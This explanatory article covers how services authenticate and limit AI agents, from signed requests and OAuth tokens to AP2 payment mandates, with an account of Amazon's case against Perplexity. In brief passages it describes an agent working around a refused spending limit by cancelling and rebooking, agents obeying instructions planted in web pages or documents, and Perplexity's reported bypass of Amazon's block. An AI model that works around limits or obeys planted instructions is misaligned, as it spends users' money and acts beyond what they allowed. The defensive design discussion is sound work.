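Suppose a thief copies the request and sends it again at 14:03. The signature is still valid and the request has not expired, but the shop has already stored the one-time value, so it rejects the copy. A copy sent at 14:06 fails because the request has expired. The expiry time saves the shop from having to store every one-time value forever, and the one-time value stops a thief from reusing the request during the five minutes before it expires. If the thief sends the copy to another shop, that shop's software puts its own domain into the signature base, so the signature no longer matches.

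A failed check can also have an innocent cause. The agent's clock may be wrong, an intermediary may have rewritten a signed header, or the provider may have changed its keys while the shop still had an old copy. A failure therefore means only that the shop has not identified the sender. RFC 9421 leaves the response to the shop, which might refuse the request, ask for a login, or treat the sender like any other unknown visitor.

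The signature protects only the parts of the request that it covers. Visa's page slightly overstates the protection when it says that the process ensures that the request is "authentic, unaltered, and comes from a trustworthy source". If the agent signs the domain and the page but not the contents of the order, somebody who can alter the request could change one pair of headphones to ten, and the signature would still be valid. Encryption makes this hard to do in transit, but companies that handle traffic for the shop often decrypt it on the way. RFC 9421 allows the agent to cover the contents too by signing a digest, which is a short fingerprint of them. The signature connects the request to a key, but the shop still needs a reason to trust whoever holds that key.

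Signing requests is more work when an agent runs on a user's own computer than when it runs in a data centre. A provider can't safely put its private key into every copy of a browser, because anyone who downloaded the browser could extract the key. The provider would have to sign each request on its own servers or give every installation a separate key.

### Who vouches for the key

A provider can vouch for itself by publishing its keys on its own website, as Web Bot Auth allows and OpenAI has done for ChatGPT's agent. Almost any provider can do this, since it needs only a domain name and a key. A fraudster can also get both in an afternoon, so the method proves only that the request comes from whoever controls that domain. That may be enough for a shop that recognizes the domain as OpenAI's, but a small shop has no practical way to investigate hundreds of unfamiliar domains.

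A content-delivery company such as Cloudflare sits between a site and its visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks, so it can check an agent's signature before the request reaches the shop. Cloudflare keeps a list of agents it recognizes. To get an agent listed, its operator has to apply, identify its traffic reliably and follow Cloudflare's rules of conduct. This takes the shop little effort, but it means one company's judgment affects many sites. In August 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, accusing it of disguising its crawlers to get around site owners' wishes. Perplexity disputed the accusation.

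Card networks have a more direct interest in how agents shop. Under the Trusted Agent Protocol, Visa approves agents, and merchants rely on its approval. A network can drop a provider whose agents cause too many disputes, which gives its register some force that a list of websites lacks. This register is also the hardest of these to join for someone running an open-source agent at home, who may nonetheless have given it clearer instructions than most users of large services give theirs. An agent that pays by bank transfer has no obvious place in a card network's register.

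Vendors who check agents often call the service "Know Your Agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks perform. The phrase usually means tracing an agent to the company or person responsible for it. There is no agreed minimum for such a check, so a shop that accepts a vendor's approval needs to know what the vendor checked.

Checking even the strictest register would not have caught the $480 headphones order, because a valid signature from a genuine agent does not show the user's limit. The Trusted Agent Protocol adds signatures that help the merchant recognize the consumer and handle the payment, but the merchant still needs a signed record of the purchase limits to know what the consumer allowed. A signature also does not show that the agent is still following its user. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, its signature on the attacker's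 order will be as valid as its signature on the user's.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Some shops want to block an agent once they have identified it. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is the leading American case on whether they can.

According to Amazon's complaint, as summarized in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025 to keep Perplexity's Comet out of customers' private accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. On October 31, in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop and accused it of having "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued in November.

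The case over the AI assistant Comet relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Comet's users had agreed to let the assistant into their accounts, so the case seemed to depend on whether their permission was enough to authorize its access.

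On March 9, 2026, Judge Chesney of the federal district court in northern California held that Perplexity's assistant probably was not authorized to enter Amazon customers' accounts. She granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, barring Perplexity from sending the assistant into those accounts. As Wu explains in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, the judge accepted that the assistant entered "with the Amazon user's permission" but held that Perplexity lost its right to enter when Amazon objected. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a rival social media service needed permission from both Facebook's users and Facebook itself. In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, McCarthy (2026) called the order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the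 hacking law to agents.

The injunction had little practical effect. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that the judge refused to make Amazon post the $1 billion bond Perplexity wanted as security, and refused to suspend the order during an appeal. Perplexity appealed the next day. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit had suspended the order by March 17.

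On August 4 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. It focused on who had accessed Amazon's computers, whereas the district court had emphasized a different point. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the panel's description of how the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. On the evidence before the court, all communication with Amazon came from the user's computer. The panel therefore held that the user, with the assistant's help, had accessed Amazon, and that Perplexity had not. The assistant could not itself break the law because it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

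The panel also worried that if Perplexity was hacking Amazon, a customer who asked the assistant to buy something might be guilty of helping it. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalize such customers. The California claim failed for the same reasons. California's statute is broader than the federal one, but McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the court still looked for the person who accessed the computers or caused the access.

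### Why the user's permission did not settle the matter

In the August decision, the panel found that Perplexity had not accessed anything, so it never reached the question of authorization and did not hold that an agent may access any site its user may access. *Power Ventures* remains good law, and a provider that does access a site may still need the site's permission as well as the user's.

Where the agent runs could therefore decide the next case. Many agents, including ChatGPT's, connect to shops from computers in the provider's data centre. The panel expressly left open whether a provider with more control over its agent might access a site's servers. Wu argues that the agent's location is a poor basis for a rule, since neither the user nor the site can easily see where it runs. He proposes asking whom the agent was acting for. A provider whose agent carries out its user's request would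 be presumed to share the user's right of access, unless the site showed that the provider had used the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product.

Wu's test is fairer to users than one based on a server's location, but it could be hard to apply. The site doesn't see the user's instruction, so it can't tell whether a page the agent opened was part of the task. Wu replies that the site can examine the requests it receives and get the rest through litigation. That may satisfy a company with Amazon's resources, but it doesn't much help a small shop deciding whether to admit an agent today.

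Hacking law is only one source of a site's right to refuse an agent. In a footnote, the panel said its decision did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". A customer's right to use a shop account comes from a contract with the shop. If that contract forbids agents, a customer who sends one may be in breach, and the agent may have no right to be on the site even though it has actual authority from the customer.

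Amazon has since moved its argument onto this ground. On August 18, according to FindLaw, it asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on September 10. On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law rather than hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. That accusation could matter a good deal, because the August decision was limited to the evidence then before the court. As of early December 2026, the amended complaint was the latest reported step, the injunction was no longer in place, and neither side had won a final judgment.

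Amazon blocked another agent, Meta's Muse, before a ruling. Meta had declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse. Over the weekend before it filed the complaint, Amazon began telling customers who sent Muse to the store that an unauthorized AI agent violated conditions they had accepted.

### Should a site be able to refuse its customers' agents?

Amazon's most persuasive reason for refusing agents is security. In its complaint against Perplexity, quoted by Educated Guesswork, Amazon warns that criminals can hijack a browser assistant and use it to steal data. A store that lets such an assistant into its customers' accounts may be blamed if something goes wrong. Amazon also says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods and kept whatever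 users shared in secure storage. A store cannot easily check which company is right, which is a reason to let it be cautious.

Amazon also argues that a business should be free to choose its partners. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is less convincing for an agent working inside a customer's own account, because the store has already agreed to deal with that customer.

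Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalized shopping pages it has spent decades developing. Techdirt says Amazon designed those pages to make people buy more than they came for. An agent that buys only the requested item loses the store additional sales, but that may be exactly what the customer wanted. This seems the weakest reason for refusing agents, at least when the customer knows what the agent will skip.

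Perplexity has called Amazon's demands bullying and a threat to users' choice, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). EFF, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in the appeal, arguing that users operate the tool. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the panel's opinion, was also concerned about consumers and thought an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

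Wu makes the more technical argument that Amazon's barrier turned away customers with valid passwords because of the software they had chosen, which he considers a contract term written in code. He cites an earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, in which a support company used automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited to download files its clients were entitled to have. The court held that using a forbidden method to take permitted data did not violate California's hacking statute. This is a good argument against treating a customer's choice of software as a crime, but it does not show that the site must admit the software. A bank, for example, could reasonably bar a program that leaks passwords even when the account holder prefers it.

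Amazon's position is complicated by its "Buy for Me" feature, which sends an agent to buy from other retailers' sites on behalf of its customers. As Wu observes, every large platform may soon send out agents as well as receive them, and a rule that let any site make an unwelcome agent illegal would apply to all of them.

The legal scholar Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's account of the August decision, finds no easy answer. Sites need some power to exclude software, if only to fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim more than they need. If every site can set its own contractual barriers, ordinary people risk breaking rules they have never read. Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets. Amazon might similarly succeed against Perplexity on grounds other than access.

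If the provider is not responsible for the access, the site may take action against the user instead. Techdirt warns that a demand letter could frighten customers even if no lawsuit followed. Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of customers who break those terms by sending agents, though Wu found nothing in the record to suggest it had done so to anyone using Comet's assistant. Amazon probably held back because closing accounts would punish customers whose business it wants.

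A rule that agents must identify themselves is easier to defend than a right to refuse them all, because it lets a shop look into an agent's record and places little burden on an honest provider. But a signature also makes an agent easy to block, so a provider that expects to be turned away has a strong incentive to send its agent unsigned through the ordinary web pages, where the shop learns least about it. Muse already shops through those pages, so this is a practical concern for shops that want to know when an agent is buying.

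Some companies deal with the problem by agreeing on terms in advance. Wu points to Shopify's Agentic Storefronts, which let agents find products and check out through Shopify's own systems, and to the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, under which the merchant remains the seller. A provider with such an agreement has no reason to disguise its agent. But these arrangements require the shop's consent, so they don't help a user whose preferred store refuses the agent.

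## Checking what an agent may do in a user's account

After an airline, bank, clinic or email provider lets an agent in, it has to work out what the agent is allowed to do in the user's account. The agent's task might be to change a booking or read a message rather than buy anything, and mistakes can be harder to undo than a bad purchase. An airline can often reverse a booking change, but a clinic can't take back a test result it sent to the wrong person.

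### Impersonation and delegation

The quickest way to let an agent into an account is to give it the user's password. Engineers call this impersonation, because the agent appears to the service as the user. People now commonly do this with personal and work accounts, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops technical standards.

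An agent with a user's password can do everything the user can. If it only needs to reschedule a flight, it can also cancel the return leg, spend the user's points and read their passport details. To remove the agent's access, the user has to change the password.

An agent working in a browser where the user is already logged in causes much the same problem without learning the password. In the OpenID Foundation paper, South points out that such agents bypass the permissions a service sets for software that connects to it directly.

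The alternative is delegation, in which the service gives the agent its own credential, identifying both the agent and the user. The service can then limit what the agent does, log its actions separately and revoke its access without affecting the user's. NIST considers this harder for consumer services than inside a company. A company can register its own agents and issue their credentials, but an airline has little control over the agents its customers bring. The FIDO Alliance and other standards bodies are in the early stages of developing ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user's identity. NIST expects password sharing to continue unless the secure method is also easy to use.

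### How OAuth gives an agent access

Delegation usually relies on OAuth, the standard for giving software access to an account without sharing the user's password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical example of an online calendar that reads a user's itinerary from an airline. An agent that rebooks flights can get access the same way.

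The user signs in on the airline's own page and approves the requested permissions on a consent screen. The airline then sends a one-time code through the user's browser to the agent's software, which exchanges it for an access token. A safeguard called PKCE ensures that only the software that started the process can make the exchange, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.

The token contains one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as "change bookings". It also has an expiry time and an intended recipient, called the audience. The audience matters when a user connects an agent to more than one service. If the airline accepted tokens meant for a hotel, a dishonest hotel could reuse its guests' tokens at the airline.

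The airline's authorization server issues the token, and the airline's booking system accepts it. These are often separate programs. The booking system can apply only the limits it finds in the token or looks up elsewhere.

### What a token contains

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which look like long strings of random characters until software decodes them. This simplified example uses invented values and shows the expiry time in a readable format.

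```json
{
  "iss": "airline-login",
  "aud": "airline-bookings",
  "sub": "customer-4471",
  "act": { "sub": "rebooking-agent-82" },
  "scope": "change_bookings",
  "exp": "5 December 2026, 15:00 UTC"
}
```

The first two lines give the issuer and the audience. The "sub" (subject) line identifies the user whose account it is, and the "act" (actor) line identifies the agent using it. The airline can therefore record that agent 82 changed customer 4471's booking. Without the "act" line, its records might show only that the customer changed it. The authorization server signs the whole token.

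Engineers call this an on-behalf-of token. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how the agent's software presents its own credential along with a token the user has already approved, and the authorization server issues a new token that identifies both the agent and the user. South recommends using these tokens instead of impersonation. But the agent's name in the token is only as reliable as the registration behind it. Some systems let any software register itself automatically, which South warns can produce large numbers of clients that nobody can trace to a company or person.

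### Binding the token to a key

Anyone who gets hold of an ordinary access token can use it until it expires. NIST warns that organizations often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that carries tokens between many tools and services gives thieves more chances to copy one.

RFC 9449, a standard known as DPoP, makes a copied token useless without the matching private key. The agent's software creates a key pair and keeps the private key. When the airline issues the token, it includes a fingerprint of the public key. For each request, the software signs a short statement containing the request's type and destination address, the time, a one-time value and a fingerprint of the token. The airline checks this signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint in the token.

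A thief who finds the token in a log can't sign the statement. Copying a whole request doesn't help much either, because the address, time and one-time value prevent its reuse, as they do with signed web requests. Like those signatures, DPoP doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the agent's computer or tricks the agent into making the request. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines to help organizations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

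### A $210 change under a $150 limit

Suppose a user tells an agent to move a flight to the morning and spend no more than $150 on the change. The agent finds a morning flight that would cost $210 and requests it. The agent's token is genuine, unexpired and meant for the airline's booking system, and its scope allows changes to bookings. The airline makes the change because the token doesn't include the $150 limit.

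The airline could create a scope for changes of up to $150, but it would need another for every other amount, and more again to distinguish one booking from another. RFC 9396, the standard for rich authorization requests, lets software ask for a detailed permission instead. The agent's software could include these details when it asks for access:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "flight_change",
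  "actions": ["rebook"],
  "identifier": "booking-QX7P2L",
  "max_cost": { "amount": "150.00", "currency": "USD" }
}]
```

The consent screen can then ask the user to approve a change to this one booking for up to $150. After the user agrees, the authorization server puts these details in the token, and the booking system compares the limit with the price of the change. It refuses the $210 request, although the same token would have allowed a $140 change.

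RFC 9396 provides a format for such limits, but the airline has to define the "flight_change" type and decide what counts toward the maximum. The $150 might cover only the fare difference, or also the change fee and a new seat. An authorization server must reject a type it does not recognize, so an agent's software can't impose a spending limit on an airline that has never defined one. Signed purchase limits, such as AP2's mandates, address a similar problem for payments.

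A limit can also get lost after somebody has recorded it correctly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The structured record of this permission includes both the document and the recipient, but the system that issues the credential reduces the record to a general permission to send mail. Even if the mail service validates that credential correctly, it cannot stop the agent from writing to Bob.

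Zhou and Zhang require every effect that the credentials and checks make possible to be in the set of effects the user approved. The "change_bookings" scope fails this test as soon as the airline issues the token, because it makes a $210 change possible even if the agent never requests one. The airline can therefore find the flaw by examining its own permissions, before an agent overspends. Software can automate the test only if somebody has precisely described the permission and the possible effects, and if the agent has no unmonitored way to act.

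Checking each request against the limit still isn't enough, because several requests can exceed it together. An agent could make two $100 changes to the same booking when the limit is $150. It could also request a $140 change, lose the connection before the airline answers, and then choose a different flight for $120. If both requests succeed, the user pays $260.

Zhou and Zhang recommend that the system reserve part of the spending limit before each action. It has to check the limit and reserve the amount in one indivisible step, so that two requests can't both be approved against the same money. Online services often recognize a repeated request by an identifier that stays the same each time. This works less well for agents, because an agent may respond to a timeout with a new plan and a different request.

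The airline therefore has to keep the running total itself. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that a token's contents stay fixed once the server has issued it, so the token can't record what the agent has already spent. It also doesn't change if the user later lowers the limit to $100.

Keeping the user's limits in the account solves part of this problem. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a prototype website where users set what their agents may access. The site checks these settings whenever an agent requests data and rejects anything outside them. In the example configuration, a high-trust agent can work for two hours before authenticating again, and a low-trust agent for five minutes. An airline could store a $150 limit in a similar way and let the user change it at any time. But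 users would have to set their limits separately at every service.

### The airline's checks in order

An airline that uses all of these methods can check a request in the following order.

| Check | What a failure means | The $210 request |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and issuer | Somebody forged or altered the token, or the airline has an outdated key | Passes |
| Intended recipient | The software sent a token meant for another service, by mistake or as an attack | Passes |
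| Expiry and revocation | The token has run out, or the user has withdrawn permission | Passes |
| Proof of the private key | Somebody may have stolen the token, or the agent's software has a fault | Passes |
| User and agent | The account is closed, or the airline has blocked this agent | Passes |
| Scope | The user never allowed this kind of action | Passes |
| Detailed limits | The action is of the right kind, but the amount or the booking is wrong | Fails |
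| Earlier requests | The agent has used up the limit, or an earlier attempt may have succeeded | Not reached |
| The user's own rights | The user could not make this change either, for example because the fare forbids it | Not reached |

The airline checks the signature first because it can't trust anything else in the token without it. A failure in the first four rows usually points to a problem with the token or the software presenting it, but a genuine agent can fail on scope or limits because it needs more permission. The airline should state in its reply which kind of check failed, so that an honest agent can tell whether it needs a new token or more permission from its user.

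NIST warns that an agent may also respond to a refusal by looking for another way to reach the same goal. If its token allows cancellations and new bookings, it could avoid the rebooking limit by canceling the original flight and buying a morning ticket for $210. To prevent this, the airline has to apply the limit to every combination of actions that would move the passenger to another flight, or leave the cancellation and booking permissions out of the token.

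### Who writes the limits

All of these checks depend on how accurately the recorded permission reflects the user's instruction.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as particular files or tools. They recommend relying mainly on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce them even when a language model misunderstands its instructions or obeys an attacker. In their example, a user allows an agent to work on the folders for one project but not on financial folders. A language model turns this into a formal rule listing the folders, which the user corrects and approves. South and colleagues left to future work how reliably models translate instructions into such rules.

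Resource limits suit a mail host or a company's file store, but they wouldn't prevent the agent from choosing the expensive flight. A $140 change and a $210 change affect the same booking, so the airline has to limit how much the action can cost as well as which resource it can affect.

South and colleagues also proposed a way for users to sign these limits themselves. In their design, one token identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token links the two and states what the agent may do and until when. The user signs the delegation token. This signature is more useful to a service that never saw the user approve anything than to an airline that showed its own consent screen. Users would need signing keys, and most would depend on a phone or a provider to manage them.

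A clinic could use the token describing the agent to check what kinds of data the agent can read. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that can read only text but logs in with credentials that do not disclose this. The portal gives it a patient's full record, which it has permission to see and which includes a video assessment. The agent makes a recommendation without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use everything.

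### When the agent chooses its own permissions

In OAuth, the software normally chooses which permissions to request. If that software is an agent, a language model may make the choice. Zhou and Zhang describe one research system that picks permissions whose meaning resembles the task, and another, MiniScope, that picks the permissions needed for a proposed plan.

These methods can prevent an agent from asking for permissions its plan does not need, but the plan itself may be unnecessarily intrusive. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for preparing a report. One processes approved records locally, while the other retrieves a larger set of data and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission the agent requests, so a user who sees only that request cannot tell that a less intrusive plan would have worked.

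An agent may also ask for more access because of something it has read. Suppose a user allows an agent to send a summary to a business partner. The agent may look up the partner's address in a trusted directory. If a document it opens contains an instruction to copy in somebody else, Zhou and Zhang would treat this as a request for new permission, which the document has no authority to grant. The agent's reason for adding a recipient isn't visible to the mail host, so the host should not treat the agent's request as evidence that the user agreed. A sensible policy is to let agents propose wider permissions but grant them only if the user, or a rule the user has already approved, allows it.

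### Consent fatigue

An agent with narrow permissions can end up asking the user many questions. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks. The agent might make hundreds of changes within seconds, and the analyst could not review each one.

An agent that asks for approval too often is likely to teach its user to approve by reflex. NIST compares this to a known attack in which thieves send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim taps "approve". The habit also weakens the service's evidence, because the user has not really considered what they approved.

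Detailed limits can reduce how often the user is asked to approve something. With a $150 limit in the token, the airline can accept a $90 change without asking the user and ask only about the $210 one. For larger tasks, South similarly recommends that the user set a budget or other policy, that software enforce it, and that only unusual requests go back to the user. Zhou and Zhang suggest treating related actions as one request if they carry out a single decision.

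The user may be asleep or at work when the agent needs an answer. South recommends a standard called CIBA, which lets the agent's software request approval through the authorization server. The user responds on their phone, and the agent can meanwhile work on other parts of the task. The request can include a short explanation from the agent's software, but the airline should add the $210 price from its own records, since the agent may have misunderstood the cost.

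### Revoking an agent's access

An agent may keep its access for a while after a user disconnects it. The authorization server can immediately stop issuing new tokens, but if the booking system checks only a token's signature and expiry time, a token issued five minutes before the disconnection will keep working until it expires.

The booking system could check each token with the authorization server whenever an agent presents it, which is slower but catches a withdrawn permission. The airline could also use tokens that last only a few minutes. When a different company manages the user's login, South points to the Shared Signals Framework, a standard companies can use to notify each other of security events in near real time. South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. A token that allows only one rebooking limits the damage an agent can do if the airline learns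 late that the token was revoked.

Zhou and Zhang explain that even immediate revocation can stop an agent only from reading more of a user's mail, not from using messages it has already copied. Revocation also doesn't cancel a rebooking request the agent has already submitted. If the connection failed before the airline replied, revocation prevents another attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. The airline should keep a record of that request and treat the money as possibly spent until it knows the outcome.

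An agent's apparent authority can outlast the user's decision to withdraw permission, so it also matters whom the user tells. Disconnecting the agent on the airline's own site notifies the airline, but deleting the agent's app may not, unless the agent provider tells the airline.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is considering how organizations should apply these standards to agents. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments on a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that they received more than 600 formal responses. The August post on password sharing drew on those comments, and a second post, on design principles, followed in October. In November the project's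 web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), was still inviting comments to help NIST settle the project's scope and draft its description.

The project may not help an airline much at first. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary of the February paper by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that the project does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might. A company could use the resulting guidance to manage agents it has chosen and registered, but an airline has to deal with whatever agent its customer connects. For now, it has to define its own spending limits and decide which agents' credentials to trust.

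## Checking a purchase against the user's signed limits

An airline can write a customer's $150 limit into an access token because the airline itself showed the customer the consent screen. A shop dealing with a user's agent for the first time has no record of the user's limit, so it needs one that somebody else created and signed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) defines such a record, called a mandate. Google published version 0.1 of the protocol in September 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026. *ActWithin* (2026), a paper on limiting wrong payments by agents, still used version 0.2 in late November.

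Many web pages still use the names from version 0.1. *Agent Payments Protocol* (Mehrotra, 2025), PayPal's announcement of its support, describes a cart mandate for purchases the user approves on the spot, an intent mandate for purchases the agent makes later, and a payment mandate that lets the card issuer see that an agent is involved. Version 0.2 has a checkout mandate and a payment mandate, each in an open and a closed form, and no cart or intent mandates. The payment mandate now also carries the user's limits on what the agent may pay.

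### The five roles in a purchase

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods, fills the basket and makes the purchase. The merchant supplies the checkout, which lists the exact goods, prices and terms, and completes the order. The credential provider manages the user's payment methods and releases one for a purchase, as a digital wallet does. The merchant payment processor takes the payment for the merchant. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves the limits, for example in a banking app. The card network may also check the payment mandate.

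AP2 treats every language model as a possible attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably stop one from obeying instructions an attacker has planted. A language model may run the shopping agent or speak for the merchant, but it may not run the trusted surface, and deterministic software must perform all the checks. AP2 leaves identifying the agent to other protocols, such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol.

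One company can play several roles. An agent provider might supply the trusted surface in its own app and store the user's cards, which would make it the credential provider as well.

### Checkout and payment mandates

The agent shows the merchant a checkout mandate, which records what the agent may buy. The payment mandate, which records what the agent may pay, goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the network. An open mandate sets limits before anyone has fixed the purchase, while a closed mandate authorizes one exact checkout or payment.

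If the user is present when the basket is ready, the trusted surface displays it and the user approves the closed mandates, much as in ordinary online shopping. A user who wants the agent to complete the purchase in their absence approves open mandates instead. The agent later finds the headphones, signs the closed mandates with its own key, and presents them together with the open ones.

Suppose the user has approved two models of headphones from one shop. With invented values, the limits in the open checkout mandate would look like this:

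```json
"constraints": [
  { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
    "allowed": [{ "id": "shop-1", "name": "Shop Example" }] },
  { "type": "checkout.line_items",
    "items": [{
      "id": "headphones",
      "acceptable_items": [
        { "id": "HP-200", "title": "Model 200" },
        { "id": "HP-300", "title": "Model 300" }
      ],
      "quantity": 1
    }] }
]
```

The open payment mandate would contain these:

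```json
"constraints": [
  { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 30000 },
  { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
    "allowed": [{ "id": "shop-1", "name": "Shop Example" }] },
  { "type": "payment.reference",
    "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of the open checkout mandate" }
]
```

The maximum is in cents, so 30000 means $300. The reference at the end ties the payment to the open checkout mandate, which stops the agent from spending the $300 on something else. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the maximum in whole cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. A developer who followed that example and wrote 300 for a $300 limit would limit the user to $3.

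The $300 limit appears only in the payment mandate. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines just two types of limit for the merchant to check, one on merchants and one on items, and neither includes a price.

AP2 also has a limit called `payment.budget`, which caps the total when a user lets an agent use the same permission repeatedly, for example for a weekly grocery order. Whoever checks this limit has to keep a running total. The amount range applies to each payment separately and covers the whole payment, so $290 headphones with $25 for delivery would fail a $300 limit. A user who meant $300 before delivery would need to notice this on the trusted surface and ask for a higher maximum.

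### Showing each party only what it needs

A user may not want one shop to know which other shops or products they would have accepted. AP2 handles this with selective disclosure. Before signing, the software replaces each shop and product on the lists with a hash, a fingerprint computed from the entry and a random value called a salt. The signature covers the hashes. The agent then gives the shop the original text and salt for only the entries the shop needs, such as its own name and the model in the basket. The shop recomputes those hashes and checks that they appear in the signed mandate.

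Without the salt, a shop could hash every product in its catalogue and see which ones matched. The trusted surface can also add dummy hashes to hide how many alternatives the user approved.

The credential provider sees the amount, the payee and the card, but only a hash of the checkout, so it can't tell from the mandate whether the user is buying headphones or a coat. The signed checkout has to contain something unpredictable so that the provider can't guess its contents. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an open format for orders between agents and shops. Its *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which explains how to use AP2 within UCP, points out that AP2 version 0.2 contradicts itself on how to make the checkout unpredictable. One passage bars signature methods that always give the same result for the same text, while another accepts them if the text is random enough. Until AP2's maintainers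 resolve this, a shop that follows the stricter rule will satisfy both.

### The merchant's checks in order

Suppose the agent chooses Model 200 at $280. The shop first signs its own checkout, which states the model, the price, the total and terms such as delivery. The agent puts a hash of this signed checkout into its closed checkout mandate. When the agent submits the order, the shop's software makes these checks:

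1. Signature: The shop checks the signature on the open mandate and confirms that it trusts the signer, who may be the user or the agent's provider. If this fails, somebody may have altered the mandate, or the shop may not know the signer.
2. Key binding: The open mandate contains the agent's public key. The shop confirms that the matching private key signed the closed mandate and that the closed mandate contains a hash of this particular open one. A thief who has only copied the open mandate fails here.
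3. Expiry: AP2 recommends the shortest period that allows the agent to finish its task. The open mandates in its documentation last an hour, which is enough to buy headphones today but not to wait for a sale.
4. The shop's own checkout: The shop hashes the latest checkout it signed and compares the result with the hash in the closed mandate. If the price has risen to $295 in the meantime, the hashes differ and the agent needs a new closed mandate.
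5. Constraints: The shop compares its checkout with each limit in the open checkout mandate. It has to count any limit it doesn't recognize as failed.

If the user approved the basket directly, there is no open mandate to check. The shop verifies the signature on the closed mandate and compares the hashes.

The shop then returns a signed checkout receipt containing the result, the time, a hash of the closed mandate, and either an order number or an error. A payment receipt does the same for the payment. The agent can tell from the error code whether it is worth continuing. If the mandate doesn't permit the purchase, the purchase can't go ahead, but if the shop couldn't evaluate one of the limits, the shop can ask for the user to come back and approve the exact basket.

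UCP adds a safeguard against skipping these steps. Once the shop and the agent's software have agreed to use AP2, the shop must refuse any order in that session that arrives without a checkout mandate. This rule doesn't stop the agent from leaving the session and buying the same headphones through the shop's ordinary web pages.

### Matching the basket to the approved products

For one pair of headphones, the shop only has to find the product's identifier on the approved list and confirm that the quantity is one. Larger orders are harder to check. In AP2's example, the user approves one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one particular pair of socks. A basket with the red shoes and the socks passes, but one with both pairs of shoes fails, as does one with shoes but no socks.

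A simple program can get this wrong when the lists overlap. Suppose the user wants a pair of headphones for themselves, either Model 200 or Model 300, and another pair for a child, which must be Model 200. The basket contains one of each. A program that matches Model 200 to the user's own request first has only Model 300 left for the child, so it rejects a valid order. AP2 suggests solving this as a maximum flow problem, a standard calculation that here finds the assignment with the most matches. The basket passes if the number of matched items equals both the number requested and the number in the basket.

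The match has to account for everything in the basket, so it also catches extras. If the shop adds a $20 warranty as a separate item, the order fails because nobody requested the warranty. But if the shop raises the price of the headphones by $20, the items still match and only the payment limit can catch the change.

One open checkout mandate also can't cover purchases in two separate checkouts. *ActWithin* notes that the item limit doesn't support splitting a mandate this way. A user who wants headphones from one shop and a case from another would have to approve two mandates.

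### Who catches the $480 price

If the $480 pair is a model that isn't on the user's list of approved products, the shop rejects the order regardless of price.

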